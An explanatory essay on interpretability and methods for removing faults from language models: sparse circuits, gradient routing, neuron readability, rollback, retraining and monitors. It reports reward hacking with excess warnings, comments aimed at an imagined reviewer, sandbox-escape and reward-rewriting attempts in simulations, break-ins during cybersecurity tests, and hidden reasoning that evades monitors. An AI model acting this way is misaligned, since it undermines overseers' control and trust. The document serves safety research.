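Gradient routing controls where a model stores one chosen function but leaves the rest of the model as tangled as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the whole model easier to separate. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

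They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they replaced everything else with average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model had no adequate backup.

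The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double, and the head copies this information to the end of the text. The circuit needs only nine connections, but its parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network. A developer who deleted those parts would also cut 32 connections that the circuit doesn't need, and would have to find out what they do. In an ordinary model, each neuron would have thousands of connections.

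*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. That could eventually let developers delete single connections instead of whole neurons. But large parts of these models' computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

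Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, a much larger increase than gradient routing requires. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones in ability.

The researchers therefore also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a text and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. This approach might help developers find what to edit in an existing model, but it wouldn't make that model's own parts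 easier to separate.

### The limits of planning ahead

Gradient routing works only for functions that developers can name before the relevant training begins. If they discover a year later that a model's knowledge of some other subject is dangerous, they have no module to remove. Sundara Rajan and colleagues accept that developers will still need unlearning for anything they identify after training. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but some examples still need labels. Developers would find it hard to label examples of a state such as desperation, which affects text on every subject and nobody had planned for.

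The experiments on incomplete labels may also overstate how well these methods work. Researchers usually left examples unlabelled at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as an unusual topic or a foreign language. The reserved weights might then learn nothing that helps with the kinds it missed. GRAFT's tests were more realistic because its monitors consistently missed particular kinds of text, but those monitors were simple rules, whereas a developer would probably use language models.

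All these models are far smaller than the best current ones. The largest trained from scratch had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Most of the experiments on removing knowledge measured how well a model predicts text, which is an indirect measure of whether it could help somebody carry out an attack. It is also unknown whether GRAM's modules would stay separate during post-training. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

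Some abilities may still be inseparable, because dangerous and legitimate work rely on some of the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage another that depends on it, and claim only that routing could make this trade-off less severe.

As with erased facts, a capable model may infer the removed knowledge, or a user may supply it in the prompt. In a discussion of GRAM on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that removal would still help, because a company that runs its own model could notice someone supplying large amounts of virology, and reading it all would take extra computation. Both obstacles are weaker for a model with downloadable weights, because nobody monitors the prompts and reading even a long document takes little computation compared with training.

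## How much must developers understand before they change a model?

Removable modules help only with functions that developers name before training. If developers find a fault later, they must decide how much they need to know about the structures causing it before they remove anything. They may instead leave the trained model unchanged and revise the training.

### Understanding before removal

The best-known argument for understanding something before changing it comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In 1929 he imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton would not allow this until the reformer could explain why somebody had put the fence there. The reformer's failure to see a use is no evidence that there isn't one.

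Nobody had a reason for putting a neuron where it is. Training makes it likely that a part is useful somewhere, but it also leaves by-products, such as the harmful connection from "IN" to "utions", so the presumption that a part has a use is weaker than it is for a fence. Removing a neuron can do wider damage than removing a fence, though, because every later layer can use its output. Goodfire's researchers had a clear aim when they deleted the weights used for recitation, and the model still lost about a third of its arithmetic. If they had known that arithmetic used the same weights, they could have looked for a narrower edit.

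AI researchers mostly treat this view as a research programme and seldom as a rule about deletion. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Cammarata defends a version of this ambition in passages that thezvi quotes, arguing that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because each explanation constrains the ones around it. "Deception", for example, is a useful label to start from, but the building blocks behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers can find only by looking. If so, a developer who searched for a single deception part would remove the wrong thing, or only some of the right one.

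### Acting on measured results

Developers who prune a model delete weights without knowing their functions, then check what the model can still do. Doctors often rely on the same kind of evidence when they use treatments that nobody can fully explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it reduces inflammation until 1971.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted a pragmatic approach in 2025, starting from a concrete safety problem, trying simple methods first and judging them by measured results. Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. It used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Both teams were deciding what to study, so neither decision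 implies that developers may delete whatever passes a test. But the same reasoning applies to changing a model, because a developer with a harmful model can't wait for a complete theory of it.

The mixed results of earlier attempts to understand models also support this position. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapping the concepts in the same model got different maps. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text unrelated to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well as these maps or better. A developer who deletes a part because of a wrong explanation may do more harm than one who admits to having no explanation and tests thoroughly.

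In the late 1950s, doctors prescribed thalidomide as a safe sedative, but nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Tests of an edited model can also miss damage if they leave out the conditions in which it occurs.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because edits to models are harder to test than treatments in one way and easier in another. Patients' bodies are similar enough for a trial on some people to be good evidence about others, while an edit that works well on one language model can badly damage another, as REVS did. But a developer, unlike a doctor, can keep an untouched copy and run the exact model it plans to release through millions of prompts, with no risk to anyone.

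### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer who notices a fault during training may not need to remove anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes odd behaviour that researchers saw in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the model was writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. It had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty, piling up warnings and qualifications to raise its score. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training environment and resumed training.

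Anthropic didn't have to find the neurons behind the comments or the surplus warnings. All the weights in the earlier checkpoint had developed together, so the rollback left no gap for other parts to adapt to. The company did need to know roughly when the behaviour had started and what had rewarded it. If the training environment had stayed the same, the model would probably have learned the same behaviour again.

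When developers return to an earlier checkpoint to remove a fault, the amount of training they lose depends on how quickly they noticed it. If they notice a fault on day 23 of a training run, they lose three days if it appeared on day 20 and 21 days if it appeared on day 2, along with everything useful the model learned in that time. If the fault comes from pretraining, such as dangerous knowledge in the original text, no checkpoint from post-training will help, and developers would have to repeat most of the training with different data.

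Developers who change a model's training also need to know what that training teaches, and Anthropic found that it no longer did. Xataka reports that in April the company stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was creating them faster than it could check them. More than 10% had problems, and human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms. If any of these environments were in use before February, the checkpoint that Anthropic returned to was trained on them too.

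In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox (the closed system it ran in), attack outside infrastructure and rewrite its own reward function. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) adds that neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparably dangerous behaviour. This is a strong argument for correcting the source of a fault, because a developer who edited out only the sandbox escapes would probably have left the other behaviours in place. The experiment also shows that retraining on flawed data can produce a worse model than the one it replaces.

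### How readable are neurons?

How practical it is to understand a part before removing it depends partly on whether single neurons make sense. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of them do refers to neuron poles. In most recent models, a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so when the gate is open, the sign of the activation depends on u. Positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately.

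Cammarata estimates that about 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job. Including weak activations adds more related subjects. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also used only the text before each activation, so it mistakenly reported unrelated jobs for this neuron where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

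Cammarata's evidence from image models bears more directly on why neurons mix unrelated concepts. Superposition implies that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. In the last layer, where researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons, 99–100% of neurons became easy to interpret without any change in model size or training data.

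Nanda called the work interesting but objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the published examples still look like mixtures. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took for years as proof of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shapes, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. The disagreement is hard to settle because almost any set of images fits a broad enough description. The V-shape description is convincing only if it predicts the neuron's responses to new images.

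The definition of an interpretable neuron affects the results more than sampling error does. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the rise must come from better tools and different criteria. The 1.7% and 90% figures that some readers celebrated as a jump also come from two different models.

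Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, put the idea to a more objective test in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced what activates each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict its behaviour:

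- It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a passage about Colorado looks little like a random one.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations, token by token, well enough to repair 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of what a repair could restore.

The second result is better evidence that the descriptions capture what the model uses, but it leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained. Nanda's worry about incomplete pictures applies to that remainder and to combinations of neurons, since a neuron that looks harmless may contribute to something harmful together with others.

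Weak activations seem to matter less. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This doesn't show that a developer could delete 92.2% of the neurons, because a neuron that is weak on one text may be essential on the next. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but in rare cases concerns tornadoes, and few test passages would include those cases.

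testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that how readable a neuron looks depends on the text researchers use to study it. This is a serious objection for anyone who plans to delete neurons, because interpretability is most useful for behaviour that nobody expected, and ordinary text may contain little of it.

Anthropic's contribution to the dispute supports Cammarata on a narrower claim. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The first finding covers only concepts that occur at the same time. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author would pass this test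 because it adds only one concept at a time.

### Readable parts and removable parts

If Cammarata is right that most poles have one main job, a developer could find out what a neuron does before deleting it, which would satisfy much of Chesterton's demand. The developer would still have to account for the other neurons that usually share that job.

Many neurons can affect a single behaviour. *Neuron Persona Library* describes an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220, or about 4%, gave an identity other than an AI. Each neuron was tested twice, so at least 17,110 different neurons can change the answer. Forcing a neuron to an unusual value doesn't show that the model normally uses it to answer this question, so the number it relies on may be much smaller. But if so many neurons can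 override the answer, developers couldn't reliably change the model's identity by deleting one "I am an AI" neuron.

For facts, the number of neurons involved is better established. Shone and Dunlap had to disable between 44 and 273 neurons to remove most of the facts they tested. If 90% of neurons have one main job, and each neuron's chance is independent of the others', the probability that all 44 do is

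0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01

On average, about four of the 44 neurons and 27 of the 273 would have more than one job. With Cammarata's more favourable figure of 97%, the probability that all 44 have only one job rises only to about 26%. These calculations are rough because the estimates come from different models and many of the second jobs are closely related to the first. They also treat each neuron as one pole, but deleting a neuron removes both its poles, which may each have one job, unrelated to the other's.

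Even a neuron with a single job can be impossible to remove safely. The V-shape neuron helps the image model recognise cats, foxes and the fronts of some cars. A developer who wanted the model to stop recognising cats could understand this neuron perfectly and still be unable to delete only its contribution to cats. Hyperdimensional quotes Cammarata's description of neurons as more like "control flow", the part of a program that decides which steps run next, than like nouns. Programmers can read such code easily, but deleting a step that several functions call changes all of those functions.

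Readability would still improve an edit considerably. A developer who knew that a neuron detected V-shapes would know to test the model on foxes and cars after deleting it, and could choose a different neuron if cars mattered more. Developers could weigh side effects beforehand that now surprise them. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, imagines that solving interpretability would let developers deactivate a model's undesirable parts, such as those for cheating. That would work only if those parts were readable and used only for cheating.

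### What the disagreement turns on

Trusting edits to finished models means assuming that functions remain separable after training. The evidence for this varies between functions and sometimes within one. Jin and colleagues, for example, removed a watermark cleanly from one layer but not from three. Changing the training instead avoids relying on separability, but fixing a fault from pretraining this way is much slower and more expensive.

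The case for relying on measured results also depends on tests revealing the harm from an edit. This is a reasonable expectation for a customer service model that answers similar questions every day, but much less so for a model that acts on its own in unfamiliar situations, because tests on past prompts can't bound the risk of new kinds of failure.

The remaining disagreement is about how much an unnoticed error would cost. If an edit brings a benefit B, and has a probability p of causing harm that tests miss, with cost C, it is worth making when

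B > p × C

Suppose the probability p of a missed fault is 1% and the benefit of the change is worth 1. If the model summarises meetings and a missed fault would cause a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.1, and the developer should go ahead without much study. If the model controls equipment in a chemical plant and a missed fault would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10. The developer would have to bring p below 0.1% before making the change, either by testing more or by learning what the part does.

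In practice, nobody can measure p for kinds of input that the tests don't cover. Developers have more control over C, because a fault does less harm if they can detect it quickly and restore the old model. If a fault in the current model is already hurting users, waiting for a full explanation may do more damage than an imperfect edit that developers can reverse.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What developers need to know | Can they undo it? | Main drawback |
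|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A sign that reliably accompanies the fault | There is nothing to undo | The fault stays in the model |
| Steer | A direction, a suitable strength and what else the direction affects | Yes, by stopping | It can change unrelated answers |
| Edit | Which weights support the fault and what else uses them | Only with a saved copy | Tests may miss the damage |
| Roll back | When the fault began and what caused it | Yes, if they keep the later checkpoint | The model loses everything it has learned since |
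| Retrain | What in the training caused the fault | Yes, while they keep the old model | It costs the most and produces new undesigned structures |

Monitoring requires the least knowledge of the model's insides. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic added classifiers that watch for attempts to leave the test environment. According to ITmedia, they block the action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. Developers can use these classifiers without knowing which neurons produced the attempt.

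However, monitors that read only a model's words may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team therefore wants monitors that read activations. Such monitors require at least some understanding of what the activations represent.

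Developers could use readable neurons here without deleting them. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than both. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. A wrong guess about a neuron's function is easy to correct in these uses, because the developer can switch off a poor detector or stop steering, whereas a deletion based on the same guess may cause damage that nobody notices for months.

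The table applies when the developer controls every running copy of the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall an edited model or make anyone use a monitor, so a permanent change to those weights deserves more study before release than the same change on the developer's own servers. Undoing an edit also depends on having stored the earlier weights, and a developer who overwrites old checkpoints to save space may have to retrain the model instead.
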